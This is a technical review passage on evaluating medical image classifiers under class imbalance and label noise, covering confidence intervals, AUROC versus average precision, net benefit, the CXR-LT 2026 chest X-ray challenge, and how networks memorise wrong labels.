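Separating patients between the training and test sets doesn't remove every repetition. The study in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) did this, but its 3,599 reports contained only 2,842 distinct texts, and nobody checked whether the same wording appeared in both sets. The study also used an image classifier that had already been trained on the same collection, which is a risk with any downloaded model. Searching for near-duplicate images is therefore useful even when patient identifiers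 exist. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (2023), Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues searched six collections used to test skin classifiers and removed the duplicates that several dermatologists confirmed.

### What twenty positive cases can show

A test set of 1,000 patients sounds large, but if 2% have the disease, it contains only 20 positive cases. Suppose a classifier detects 18 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. The Wilson formula, which gave the intervals for label error rates, gives these for sensitivity:

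| Detected | Measured sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |

If a classifier finds 18 of the 20 diseased patients in a test set, its true miss rate may be anywhere from about one in 30 to nearly one in three. A classifier that finds all 20 could still miss about one in six in wider use. Each patient changes the measured sensitivity by five percentage points, so the ten-point gap between the first two rows comes from two patients.

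These intervals only account for chance in which patients entered the test set. As *Beyond Anatomy* (2026) notes about a similar calculation, they don't include the variation from retraining the network or the optimistic bias from reporting the best of several models. They also assume that the labels are right. If two of the 20 positive labels belong to healthy patients, a flawless classifier will have a measured sensitivity of 90%.

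Collecting 200 positive cases at a prevalence of 2% takes about 10,000 patients. It is easier to add positive cases from other years or hospitals, which narrows the confidence interval for sensitivity. The added patients should resemble those the classifier will be used on, since a test set of mostly advanced cancers would overstate how well it detects early ones. Adding positive cases also raises the prevalence in the test set, so the positive predictive value measured there has to be recalculated for the prevalence in the clinic.

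### Random errors in the test labels

If a fraction e of binary test labels flip at random, a classifier with true accuracy a agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong.

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 0.95 and e = 0.10, this is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86, so a classifier with a true accuracy of 95% would score 86%, and a perfect one would score 90%. Label noise also multiplies differences between classifiers by 1 − 2e. A second classifier with a true accuracy of 90% would score 82%, so the true gap of five points would appear as four and take a larger test set to detect.

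Small noise rates matter most for very good classifiers. Randall and Heisenberg cite a result by Lam and Stork that a classifier with a true error rate of 6% appears to have an error rate 15% higher when 1% of the test labels are wrong. The formula agrees, since the measured error rate is 6.88%. If the noise rate is known and the errors really are random, the formula can be reversed to recover the true accuracy:

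a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

For rare diseases, label errors do far more damage than the overall accuracy suggests, as in the simulation by Chavoshi and colleagues. If 2% of 10,000 patients have the disease and a tenth of the labels in each group are flipped, 180 of the 200 diseased patients are still labelled positive, but so are 980 healthy patients. A perfect classifier would then appear to have a sensitivity of 16% (180 of 1,160).

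### Errors shared with the training labels

Developers often split one collection at random into training and test sets, so both contain the same kinds of label error. When those errors are systematic, a network can learn them, and its mistakes then count as correct answers.

A hypothetical test set has 100 films, of which 10 have wrong labels of a kind that also occurs in the training data. Network A has learned to reproduce this labelling error and network B has not. Each makes five ordinary mistakes on the 90 correctly labelled films.

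| | Agrees with the label | Measured accuracy | Correct diagnoses | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 85 + 10 | 95% | 85 + 0 | 85% |
| Network B | 85 + 0 | 85% | 85 + 10 | 95% |

The worse network wins by ten points. More test films from the same source would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Test labels extracted from radiology reports can share the errors of the training labels. Olatunji and colleagues estimated that labels extracted by software represented only 55.6% of the findings that radiologists saw on the films. A network trained and tested on such labels could be scored as correct when it misses the same findings as the reports. When Fytas and colleagues scored the same chest X-ray networks against labels from reports and against labels from the images, both the scores and the ranking of the networks changed. For some findings, the network that scored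 best against one set of labels failed against the other. Where the two sets disagree, the report may be right, because the doctor who wrote it knew the patient's history. A high score can therefore reflect agreement with a labelling convention.

Networks don't always reproduce the errors in their labels. Baltay and colleagues checked how often their AI assistant, trained on the public knee labels, agreed with those labels when the panel did not. It agreed with them on 17 of 28 such films, compared with 18 of the other 22, so they found no sign of a shared bias. They could not rule out a shared bias in general, because they used only 50 films, chosen to include a fixed number of the assistant's errors.

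### The dental calculus experiment

Büttner, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning*, tested noisy training and test labels in the same experiment. They trained a network to find calculus, or hardened plaque, on bitewing radiographs, which show the crowns of the back teeth. Two dentists drew accurate boxes around the calculus. The researchers then changed the boxes' area, from a tenth of the true size to 100 times it, and trained a separate set of networks on each version. They tested every version on both accurate boxes and boxes altered in the same way as the training data. (The methods section gives 1,746 films, the abstract 2,584.)

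A detection counted as correct if the predicted and recorded boxes overlapped by more than half of the total area they covered. The network had an average precision of 0.77 when trained and tested on accurate boxes. Training on boxes with twice the true area cut this to 0.24 on accurate test data. When the test boxes were equally oversized, the score didn't fall significantly until the boxes had about 70 times the true area. Splitting one badly labelled collection into training and test sets would therefore have hidden the problem.

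Inconsistent errors in the test labels had the opposite effect, making the network look worse than it was. To imitate three dentists with different habits, the researchers shrank a third of the boxes, enlarged a third and left the rest unchanged. With size changes of 20%, performance fell significantly on the inconsistent test data, to 0.74. On the accurate test data, it did not fall significantly until the changes reached 30%.

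These errors affected the size of a box, not the diagnosis, and the drop to 0.24 exaggerates the harm. A perfectly centred box with twice the true area overlaps the correct one by exactly half, so even a slight misplacement makes it count as a miss. Heat maps of one prediction suggested that the network still relied on the calculus. The experiment is good evidence that test labels can hide consistent errors, but it gives only a weak indication of how much wrong diagnoses in the training labels would reduce performance.

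### Scoring cases on which experts disagree

Even careful adjudication leaves some cases without a clear answer. Elangovan and colleagues compare an expert's answer on such a case to the toss of a biased coin. If three of five radiologists call a film positive, another radiologist of the same skill has about a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority. An expert would therefore be expected to score only about 60% on a test set of such films, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

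They tested the idea on 500 Stanford chest films with labels from five radiologists, comparing three other radiologists with general-purpose AI models. For medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the F1 scores were:

| Films | Number | Radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five readers agree | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Four of five agree | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Three of five agree | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

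The model appeared slightly better than the radiologists on the disputed films but was far behind on the clear ones. The researchers recommend reporting results by level of agreement, with the number of films at each level. Their data show a similar gap for enlarged hearts on unanimous films, where the radiologists scored 0.70 and Gemini 3 scored 0.35, but only about six of those 162 films were positive.

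Leaving out disputed cases is risky because it makes the test easier than clinical practice. A simple check is to calculate the results twice, once counting all the disputed cases as positive and once as negative. Baltay and colleagues did this, and the assistant's benefit was not statistically significant either way. If a conclusion changes between the two calculations, the test set can't support it.

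### What the measures count

A clean test set can still give a misleading impression through the choice of measure. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right. Balanced accuracy is the average of the sensitivities of all classes, each class counting equally. With two classes it is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The formula for F1 is:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

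These measures need a threshold, the probability above which the classifier labels a patient positive. AUROC and average precision instead use the classifier's ranking of the patients.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 − specificity) at every threshold.

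To calculate average precision, researchers rank patients from the highest score to the lowest. At each diseased patient, they compute the share of patients up to and including that one who are diseased, then average these shares. Random scores give a value close to the prevalence. Many papers report almost the same quantity under the name AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve.

The next table shows how one classifier, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, performs in three populations. The last two rows assume that the scores of healthy and diseased patients follow bell curves of equal width.

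| | 50% diseased | 10% diseased | 2% diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 50% | 16% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of calling everyone healthy | 50% | 90% | 98% |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Average precision | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

The same classifier, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, has much lower precision when the disease is rare. At 50% prevalence, 5,000 of 10,000 patients have the disease. The classifier detects 4,500 of them and produces 500 false positives, so 90% of its positive results are correct. At 2% prevalence, it detects 180 of the 200 patients with the disease and produces 980 false positives, so only 180 of its 1,160 positive results, or about 16%, are correct.

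Accuracy is nearly useless for a rare disease, since labeling every patient healthy scores eight points higher than this classifier. Balanced accuracy gives that strategy 50%, the same as random guessing. But the estimate is unstable when there are few positive cases. With 20, each one changes balanced accuracy by 2.5 points.

F1 changes with prevalence and ignores true negatives, so comparing its values between hospitals is risky. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 measures against two requirements: a measure should have its best expected value when the predicted probabilities are correct, and it should either describe statistical performance or properly weigh the costs of errors. They found that only F1 failed both. When they corrected the probabilities of an ovarian cancer model, its F1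 at their chosen threshold got worse.

AUROC and average precision can also use readers' votes directly. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) count a film that three of five readers call positive as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one. This changed the ranking of networks on several chest and skin tasks, and the new rankings varied less when the researchers resampled the votes. The method can't correct a mistake that most readers share.

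### The dispute over AUROC

Many researchers consider AUROC misleading when a disease is rare. Dong and colleagues agree, and ranked the CXR-LT entries by average precision. The classifier in the table illustrates their concern. It has a high AUROC of 0.97, but at 2% prevalence five of every six positive results are false alarms. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC because even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms when healthy cases are very numerous. *VAE-Inf* (2026) adds that a large improvement in detecting the rare class may barely change AUROC.

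McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the idea that average precision is generally the better measure for imbalanced data. They show that both measures average a penalty over the diseased patients:

AUROC = 1 − average share of healthy patients who rank above a diseased patient

average precision ≈ 1 − average share of those ranked above a diseased patient who are healthy

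AUROC and average precision differ in how much weight they give each ranking mistake. Suppose a healthy patient ranks just above a diseased one, and an improved classifier swaps them. AUROC rises by the same amount wherever in the ranking this happens, but average precision rises more near the top. With 200 diseased patients among 10,000, swapping first and second place raises average precision by 0.0025. Swapping places 1,000 and 1,001, with 149 diseased patients ranked above them, raises it by less than 0.000001.

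A model's purpose determines which mistakes matter, regardless of prevalence. In cancer screening, the worst error is to give a patient with cancer a low score, and average precision gives such errors little weight. McDermott and colleagues therefore prefer AUROC for screening and for general comparisons of models. They prefer average precision when false positives are expensive and only the highest-scoring cases will be followed up, as in choosing candidate molecules for laboratory tests.

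They also warn that choosing models by average precision can favour patient groups in which the disease is more common, because those patients fill the top of the ranking. In a simulation with prevalences of 5% and 1%, improving average precision mainly benefited the 5% group, and in one version the ranking within the 1% group got worse. On four real datasets, where prevalence differed less between groups, the results were mixed.

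A search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 claiming that average precision is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

The reply is convincing about comparisons between models. AUROC also doesn't change merely because one hospital has more sick patients than another, while the average precision of an unchanged classifier can fall from 0.97 to 0.61. But the critics are right that you can't tell from AUROC alone how many alarms will be false. Van Calster and colleagues, who see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", agree that it is incomplete and that no AUROC value is enough to make a model useful. Average precision addresses the problem only indirectly, because it covers thresholds that no clinic would use. Positive predictive value at the intended threshold directly measures the proportion of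 alarms that are correct.

### A recommended set

The published version of Van Calster's guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), calls four items essential: AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. Net benefit subtracts false positives from true positives after weighting them by how much harm they do:

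net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Net benefit is the number of true positives minus a weighted number of false positives, divided by the number of patients. The weight depends on the risk threshold for operating. A threshold of 10% means accepting nine unnecessary operations to treat one cancer, so each false positive subtracts a ninth of what a true positive adds. At this threshold, the ovarian cancer model found 414 of 434 cancers among 894 women, with 164 false positives, and had a net benefit of 0.44. Extensive surgery for every woman would have had a net benefit of 0.43, so the model added little at that threshold despite an AUROC of 0.91.

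Those four items suit a single yes-or-no diagnosis. With several classes, an average can conceal a complete failure. A skin classifier that detects 95% of six classes and none of the seventh still has a balanced accuracy of 81%, and if the missing class makes up 1% of the images, its accuracy is 94%. A report on an imbalanced classifier should therefore include:

- the number of patients in every class of the test set, the source of their labels, and how often the readers agreed
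- sensitivity for every class, with a confidence interval, and for any dangerous subtype that the audit found
- specificity for every class, and positive predictive value at the prevalence expected in use
- AUROC for every class, with average precision beside it if the top of the ranking matters, and the prevalence at which it was calculated
- balanced accuracy, if readers need one number for all classes
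- a calibration plot, the plot of predicted probabilities, and net benefit over the range of thresholds that clinicians would accept

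## How imbalance and wrong labels damage image classifiers

Class imbalance lowers the predicted probability of the rare class and leaves the network with too few examples to learn well what that class looks like. Changing the decision threshold can correct only the first problem. Wrong labels also distort the predicted probabilities, and a network that trains for long enough will memorise the wrong labels.

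### Skewed frequencies

The odds of a disease are its probability divided by the probability of its absence, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0. By Bayes' rule,

log-odds given the image = log-odds before seeing the image + log(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common such an image is among diseased patients than among healthy ones. At a prevalence of 1%, the first term is log(0.01/0.99), about −4.6. An image has to be 99 times more common among diseased patients for the probability of disease to reach 50%. If it is 20 times more common, which is strong evidence, the probability is only 17%, and a classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 labels the patient healthy.

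The effect on sensitivity can be large. Suppose the classifier from the previous section, with 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity and an AUROC of 0.97, gives correct probabilities for 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill.

| Cut-off | Diseased patients found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 of 100 | 10 of 9,900 | 99.2% |
| 0.01 | 90 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 90.0% |

The network and its ranking of the patients are the same in both rows. The network has learned to recognize the disease well, but at a cut-off of 0.5 it appears to have barely learned it. That cut-off produces the fewest total errors, so anyone who tunes a classifier for accuracy will choose one close to it. Whether detecting 60 more patients justifies 980 more false alarms depends on the disease and the treatment.

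### Too few examples

The second kind of damage arises during training. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and each training step moves the weights down that slope. With cross-entropy, the pull of one film on the predicted log-odds is simple:

pull = label − predicted probability

Suppose a training set has 9,900 healthy films, labeled 0, and 100 diseased films, labeled 1, and the model starts by predicting a 0.5 probability of disease for each. Every film pushes its prediction toward its label with a force equal to the gap between them, so the healthy films push down with a total force of 4,950 and the diseased films push up with a force of 50. The quickest way to lower the loss is to reduce the predicted probability for every film, whatever it shows. This continues until the prediction reaches 1%, where the two forces are equal (9,900 × 0.01 = 100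 × 0.99 = 99).

*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) shows that networks pass through an early stage in which they have learned the class frequencies and little else, which biases their predictions strongly towards the majority class. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) calls the same early failure on the rare class the "minority initial drop". *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) examines the angle between the gradients of the two classes. If the angle is more than 90 degrees, a small gradient descent step on one class's loss raises the loss on the other, and with plain training the larger class usually determines the direction of the step.

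The network only then starts to learn what distinguishes the diseased films. For any image feature, the total pull at this point is 99 times the difference between the feature's average in diseased films and its average in healthy ones. With 5,000 films of each class, it would be 2,500 times the difference, so the imbalance makes the pull about 25 times weaker. The pull is also irregular, because if each training step uses a batch of 32 films, 72% of the batches contain no diseased film.

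A network that separates many classes uses the same internal features for all of them, and training favours the features that lower the total loss most. In HAM10000, a feature that helps to separate moles from melanomas affects more than three-quarters of the images, while one that identifies only dermatofibromas affects about 1%. The network may therefore represent a dermatofibroma mostly through features it learned for other lesions.

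Amplifying a weak signal, for instance by giving rare cases more weight, adds no information. A hundred films show a disease in only a hundred patients, and some of the features those films share will be coincidental. A large network can also memorise each film, reaching 100% sensitivity on the training set while missing new cases. New diseased patients then receive scores that overlap with those of healthy patients, so moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

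Balancing the classes without adding images gives some idea of how much the shortage matters. *Towards Democratising Low-Data Medical Image Classification* (2026) trained small networks on 50 images per class from a public skin collection. Sensitivity for the minority classes was higher than in some of the runs on the full, imbalanced data, but sensitivity for melanoma remained low. The balanced runs also used fewer images and fewer training steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing.

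When a trained classifier has low sensitivity for a rare class, the AUROC for that class helps identify the cause. A high AUROC points to the decision threshold, while a low AUROC means that the network can't separate the class well at any threshold.

### The CXR-LT 2026 challenge

Recent evidence on rare findings comes from the CXR-LT 2026 competition, which covered 30 findings. Labels for the 142,928 training films were derived from reports, while radiologists reviewed those for the 1,400 main test films. Of 72 registered teams, 21 submitted complete predictions. Dong and colleagues ranked these 21 by mean average precision, the average precision for each finding averaged over all 30. The table shows the six teams whose methods they describe, with 95% confidence intervals for the main score.

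| Place | Mean average precision | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.585 (0.540–0.621) | 0.926 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.483 (0.473–0.543) | 0.919 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.460 (0.437–0.532) | 0.883 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.430 (0.396–0.487) | 0.875 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.395 (0.373–0.458) | 0.859 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.236 (0.231–0.276) | 0.776 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

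The next four entries did no better than chance. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that these entries had AUROCs of about 0.5 and mean average precisions of about 0.06. The winning mean average precision is therefore about ten times what random guessing achieves.

The organisers applied a cut-off of 0.5 to every finding when they calculated F1. At that cut-off, the winner missed 70% of positive cases on average, despite an AUROC of 0.93. The fifth team missed 94% with an AUROC of 0.86. The choice of threshold seems to explain much of this, since the third team had the best F1 although it ranked the films less well than the first two. But class imbalance can't be the only cause, because most teams used loss functions or sampling schemes designed for rare classes, and these also shift the predicted probabilities.

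The organisers also grouped the findings by frequency. These are the average precisions:

| Place | Normal | Common (over 10%) | Medium (1–10%) | Rare (0.1–1%) | Very rare (under 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
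| 6 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that performance falls consistently as findings become rarer. The winner's score of 0.83 for very rare findings breaks that pattern, but it is based on very little data. The scores for individual findings show that the very rare group consists of emphysema, azygos lobe (an extra lobe at the top of the right lung), hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around the lung), pneumothorax, subcutaneous emphysema and pneumoperitoneum (air in the abdomen).

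For hydropneumothorax, the winner's average precision was 1.000, the fourth team's was 0.167 and the other four teams scored 0.013 or less. A single positive film would produce scores like these, because average precision would be 1 if a model ranked that film first and 1/6, or 0.167, if it ranked it sixth. The scores for subcutaneous emphysema are consistent with two positive films.

In the other four groups, the top two teams are nearly tied. Nearly all of the winner's ten-point lead comes from these six findings, and so perhaps from a handful of films. The confidence intervals don't show how fragile this lead is, because the organisers calculated them by repeatedly resampling the test films and left out a finding whenever a resample contained no positive case. A finding whose only positive film was ranked first therefore scores 1.000 in every resample that includes that film.

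The drop in average precision from 0.73 for common findings to 0.47 for rare ones is also hard to interpret. As the previous section showed, average precision falls with prevalence even when a classifier separates the classes equally well, so part of the drop must come from the rare findings' lower prevalence. AUROC for each group would have been more informative.

How difficult a finding is to classify depends on more than its frequency. The first three teams scored between 0.89 and 0.96 for azygos lobe, which is very rare but has a distinctive outline. None scored above 0.64 for an elongated aorta, which is common but a matter of degree.

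In a second task, teams had to detect six findings for which they had received no training labels. The best entry matched films to written descriptions of the findings and had a mean average precision of 0.43, compared with 0.17 for entries that performed at chance. Its AUROC was 0.81, and its sensitivity at the fixed cut-off was 10%. Average precision was 0.88 for scoliosis, which was present in most of the test films, and 0.02 for infarction, which was present in only three films.

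Dong and colleagues report that calibration varied considerably and that several entries with high AUROCs gave unreliable probabilities. Their printed calibration errors can't be used to compare teams. The winner's is 0.92, where 0 should be perfect. If its probabilities had been that far above the true frequencies, almost every film would have been over the 0.5 cut-off, yet the winner missed most positive cases. The column may show 1 minus the error, as one of the paper's charts does.

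The previous competition had shown a steeper decline. *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner's average precision was 0.57 for findings present in more than 10% of films, 0.26 for those in 1% to 10%, and 0.14 for rarer ones. But the competition's main test labels came from software that read the reports. When people checked 406 of the reports, they found that only 71% of the software's positive labels were right on average, and only 19% were right for pneumonia. With test labels that poor, even an excellent network would have scored badly on some findings, so we can't read the better results of 2026 as progress on rare diseases.

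### How networks memorise wrong labels

A large network can fit labels that have nothing to do with the images. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) traces this finding to a 2017 experiment in which networks perfectly fitted pure noise. Another 2017 study found that networks trained on real data learn general patterns first and memorise the noise later. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) attributes this order to the gradients and proves that even a simple linear model can learn in the same two phases.

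Suppose a training set contains 1,000 similar photographs of melanomas, 900 labelled correctly and 100 labelled as moles. When the predicted melanoma probability is 0.5, the pull formula gives a force of 450 from the correct labels, which raises the probability, and 50 from the wrong ones, which lowers it. The network learns the features that the photographs share and applies them to the mislabelled ones too, so in this phase it classifies most of those correctly.

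When the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the gradients from the 900 correctly labelled photographs and the 100 wrongly labelled ones cancel out (900 × 0.1 = 100 × 0.9), and the features they share can't lower the loss any further. But each wrongly labelled photograph now contributes a gradient nine times as large as a correctly labelled one does. The network can reduce the loss only by using details that distinguish the 100 photographs from the rest, such as a hair or a reflection. It then memorises the labels one image at a time, and these details cause errors on new patients.

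*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measured both phases in small networks trained with 20% to 80% of the labels wrong. After five epochs (passes through the training set), the networks predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled examples when 20% of the labels were wrong, and for 83% when 80% were. By then, they had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. Accuracy on clean test data peaked between epochs 3 and 6. Memorisation began at about epoch 10, was half complete by about epoch 20, and reached 96% to 98% of the wrong labels after 200 epochs, while test accuracy declined.

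Medical images show the same pattern. Ma and colleagues tested plain training on slides of bowel tissue with 50% symmetric label noise. Accuracy peaked at 94%, then fell to 52% by the end of training.

Networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones, but not always. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports the reverse order for arithmetic problems and pictures of handwritten digits when every training step used the whole dataset. Clinical networks normally train on small batches, so they probably follow the usual order, but a method that depends on it needs checking on the data at hand.

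### What label noise does to predicted probabilities

Even a network that memorises nothing is affected, because it learns to predict the recorded label rather than the disease. With two classes, let

- p be the true probability of disease, given the image
- a be the share of diseased patients recorded as healthy
- b be the share of healthy patients recorded as diseased

A film can receive the label "diseased" in two ways. The patient has the disease and the label is right, with probability p(1 − a), or the patient is healthy and the label is wrong, with probability (1 − p)b. Adding them gives

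probability of the label "diseased" = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = (1 − a − b)p + b

With enough data, this is what the network's output approaches. To find the true probability at which the output crosses 0.5, set the formula equal to 0.5 and solve for p:

p = (0.5 − b) / (1 − a − b)

| Flip rates | Network's output | True probability needed at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.2, b = 0.2 | 0.6p + 0.2 | 0.50 |
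| a = 0.3, b = 0 | 0.7p | 0.71 |
| a = 0, b = 0.3 | 0.7p + 0.3 | 0.29 |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.05 | 0.85p + 0.05 | 0.53 |

In the second row, 30% of diseased patients are labeled healthy, and no healthy patients are labeled diseased. A network trained on these labels classifies a patient as diseased only if the true probability is above 71%. A patient with a 60% probability of melanoma gets an output of 42% and is sent home. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the network only gets a more precise estimate of the probability that disease is recorded, not the probability that it is present. If the flip rates are known, changing the cut-off can correct the error. Here, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.35 restores the original decision.

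With symmetric noise (the first row), the errors in the two directions cancel at a probability of one half, so the best decision stays the same for any noise rate below 50%. This is true only at a cut-off of one half. The last row has the flip rates of the 10,000 films in the first section, where 1% of patients had the disease. Lowering the cut-off to 1% to allow for the rarity of the disease would flag every patient, because the output never falls below 5%. The correct cut-off would be 0.85 × 0.01 + 0.05, or 5.85%.

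Symmetric noise does less harm when there are more classes. If a share η of the labels is wrong and the errors spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes,

probability of label j = (1 − η)pⱼ + (1 − pⱼ)η/(K − 1)

The most probable class stays the most probable as long as η is below (K − 1)/K, which is 86% for the seven classes of HAM10000. The true label only needs to be more common than any single wrong one. The 50% limit that de Vos and colleagues gave applies when all the errors go to one other class. The higher limit also explains how a network can recover the true class of most mislabelled examples when 80% of the labels are wrong.

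These results assume unlimited data. With two classes, the noise shrinks the differences between outputs to 1 − a − b times their original size. For cases near the boundary, where p is close to one half, the network needs roughly 1/(1 − a − b)² times as many examples to learn these differences equally well. That is 2.8 times as many with 20% symmetric noise and 25 times with 40%, and a rare class seldom has the extra examples.

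### Errors that depend on the image

When a + b is below 1, the output rises with the true probability, so the noise doesn't change the ranking of patients or, in principle, the AUROC against the true diagnosis. Instance-dependent noise can change the ranking, because a and b then differ from image to image. Three imaginary skin lesions illustrate this, with b equal to 0 because no moles are recorded as melanomas.

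| Lesion | True probability of melanoma | Share of such melanomas recorded as moles | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical melanoma | 0.95 | 5% | 0.90 |
| Small, untypical melanoma | 0.80 | 60% | 0.32 |
| Odd-looking mole | 0.35 | 5% | 0.33 |

The network ranks the atypical melanoma below the mole, so no single threshold can classify both correctly. Adding more images labelled in the same way would reinforce the error.

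In *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020) studied real labeling mistakes rather than simulated ones. They used photographs of 402 melanomas and 402 moles, each labeled once by biopsy and once by the majority vote of an average of 21 dermatologists. The majority called 141 melanomas moles and 136 moles melanomas, so 34% of the majority labels were wrong. The researchers trained networks on each set of labels and tested them on 384 of the images, using cross-validation to keep test images out of training. The table shows the networks' accuracy.

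| Training labels | Tested against dermatologists | Tested against biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Biopsy | 64.5% | 73.8% |

Networks trained on the dermatologists' labels were almost ten points lower in true accuracy than those trained on biopsy results. But they scored more than ten points higher when tested against the dermatologists' labels, so that test alone would have made them appear more accurate.

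The dermatologists' labeling errors were related to the images. Their labels agreed with the biopsy on 65% of the test images. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the pictures, even a network that knew every biopsy result could have matched only 65% of their labels. The networks trained on their labels matched 75%, so they must have learned some of the mistakes from the images. The two overall flip rates don't show this pattern, because they were almost equal, at 35% and 34%, as they would be with symmetric noise, which shouldn't change the best decision.

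The study was small and used one type of network. All the lesions had been suspicious enough to biopsy, which made them harder than average for both dermatologists and networks to classify. The ten-point loss is therefore a poor guide to the loss in an ordinary collection with many easy moles. The evidence that networks learn human errors doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

Instance-dependent noise is also more harmful in simulations. Ma and colleagues replaced half the labels on the bowel slides with wrong ones that were plausible for each image according to another network's predictions. Plain training peaked at 77% accuracy, compared with 94% under symmetric noise at the same rate. Instance-dependent errors mostly name one or two similar tissues instead of being spread over eight, so for many images the true label is no longer the most common one.

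*Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) tested a network whose final stage can express only smooth patterns, which should make scattered errors hard to fit. With 50% symmetric noise, the network kept 90% accuracy on the same kind of slides, while the best competing method reached 58%. The paper does not claim that the network outperforms other methods under instance-dependent noise. According to the paper, these errors cluster around ambiguous cases and partly follow the boundaries between classes, so they form a smooth pattern that the network can learn.

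### Noise in some classes but not others

In a real dataset, some classes usually have much better labels than others. Whether errors in one class damage the others seems to depend on how similar the classes look. Khanal, Hasan and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the impact of class-dependent label noise in medical image classification*, compared two public collections of small images. One shows 11 organs on CT scans, which even a layman can tell apart. The other shows nine types of bowel tissue under the microscope, which look alike to an untrained eye. They left the labels of one class clean and randomly swapped labels among the others, at rates from 0% to 100%, then repeated this with two other clean classes.

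For the organs, accuracy on the clean class hardly changed. The network still recognised the left lung when every other label was wrong. For the tissues, accuracy on the clean class varied widely between runs and followed no clear pattern. For smooth muscle, it rose as noise in the other labels increased. The researchers suggest that the noise stopped the network from relying too heavily on the competing classes, but this is a guess because each setting had only about three runs.

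Accuracy on the corrupted classes fell only gradually until 80% of their labels were wrong, then collapsed. This fits the formula for symmetric noise, under which the true label remains the most common one up to an error rate of 90% for ten corrupted organs and 87.5% for eight corrupted tissues. The researchers used a correctly labelled validation set to choose the best point in training, which limited the effect of memorisation.

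The design favoured the clean class, because no image from another class was given its label. In clinical data, even when a rare class's own images are labelled correctly, many images from a common class can be mislabelled as the rare one. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that label errors among distinctive classes tend to affect only those classes, while errors among similar-looking classes can have unpredictable effects on other classes that resemble them.

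### Recent controlled tests

Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, tested what happens when wrong labels enter the rare classes. They added errors to a collection of 25,331 skin images with eight classes and an imbalance ratio of about 54. They took image features from a large general-purpose network, which they left unchanged, and trained only a small classifier on top, using a loss that gave rare classes extra weight. The table shows balanced accuracy.

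| Labels changed | Symmetric noise | Asymmetric noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| 10% | 58.3% | 63.8% |
| 20% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| 30% | 48.8% | 55.9% |
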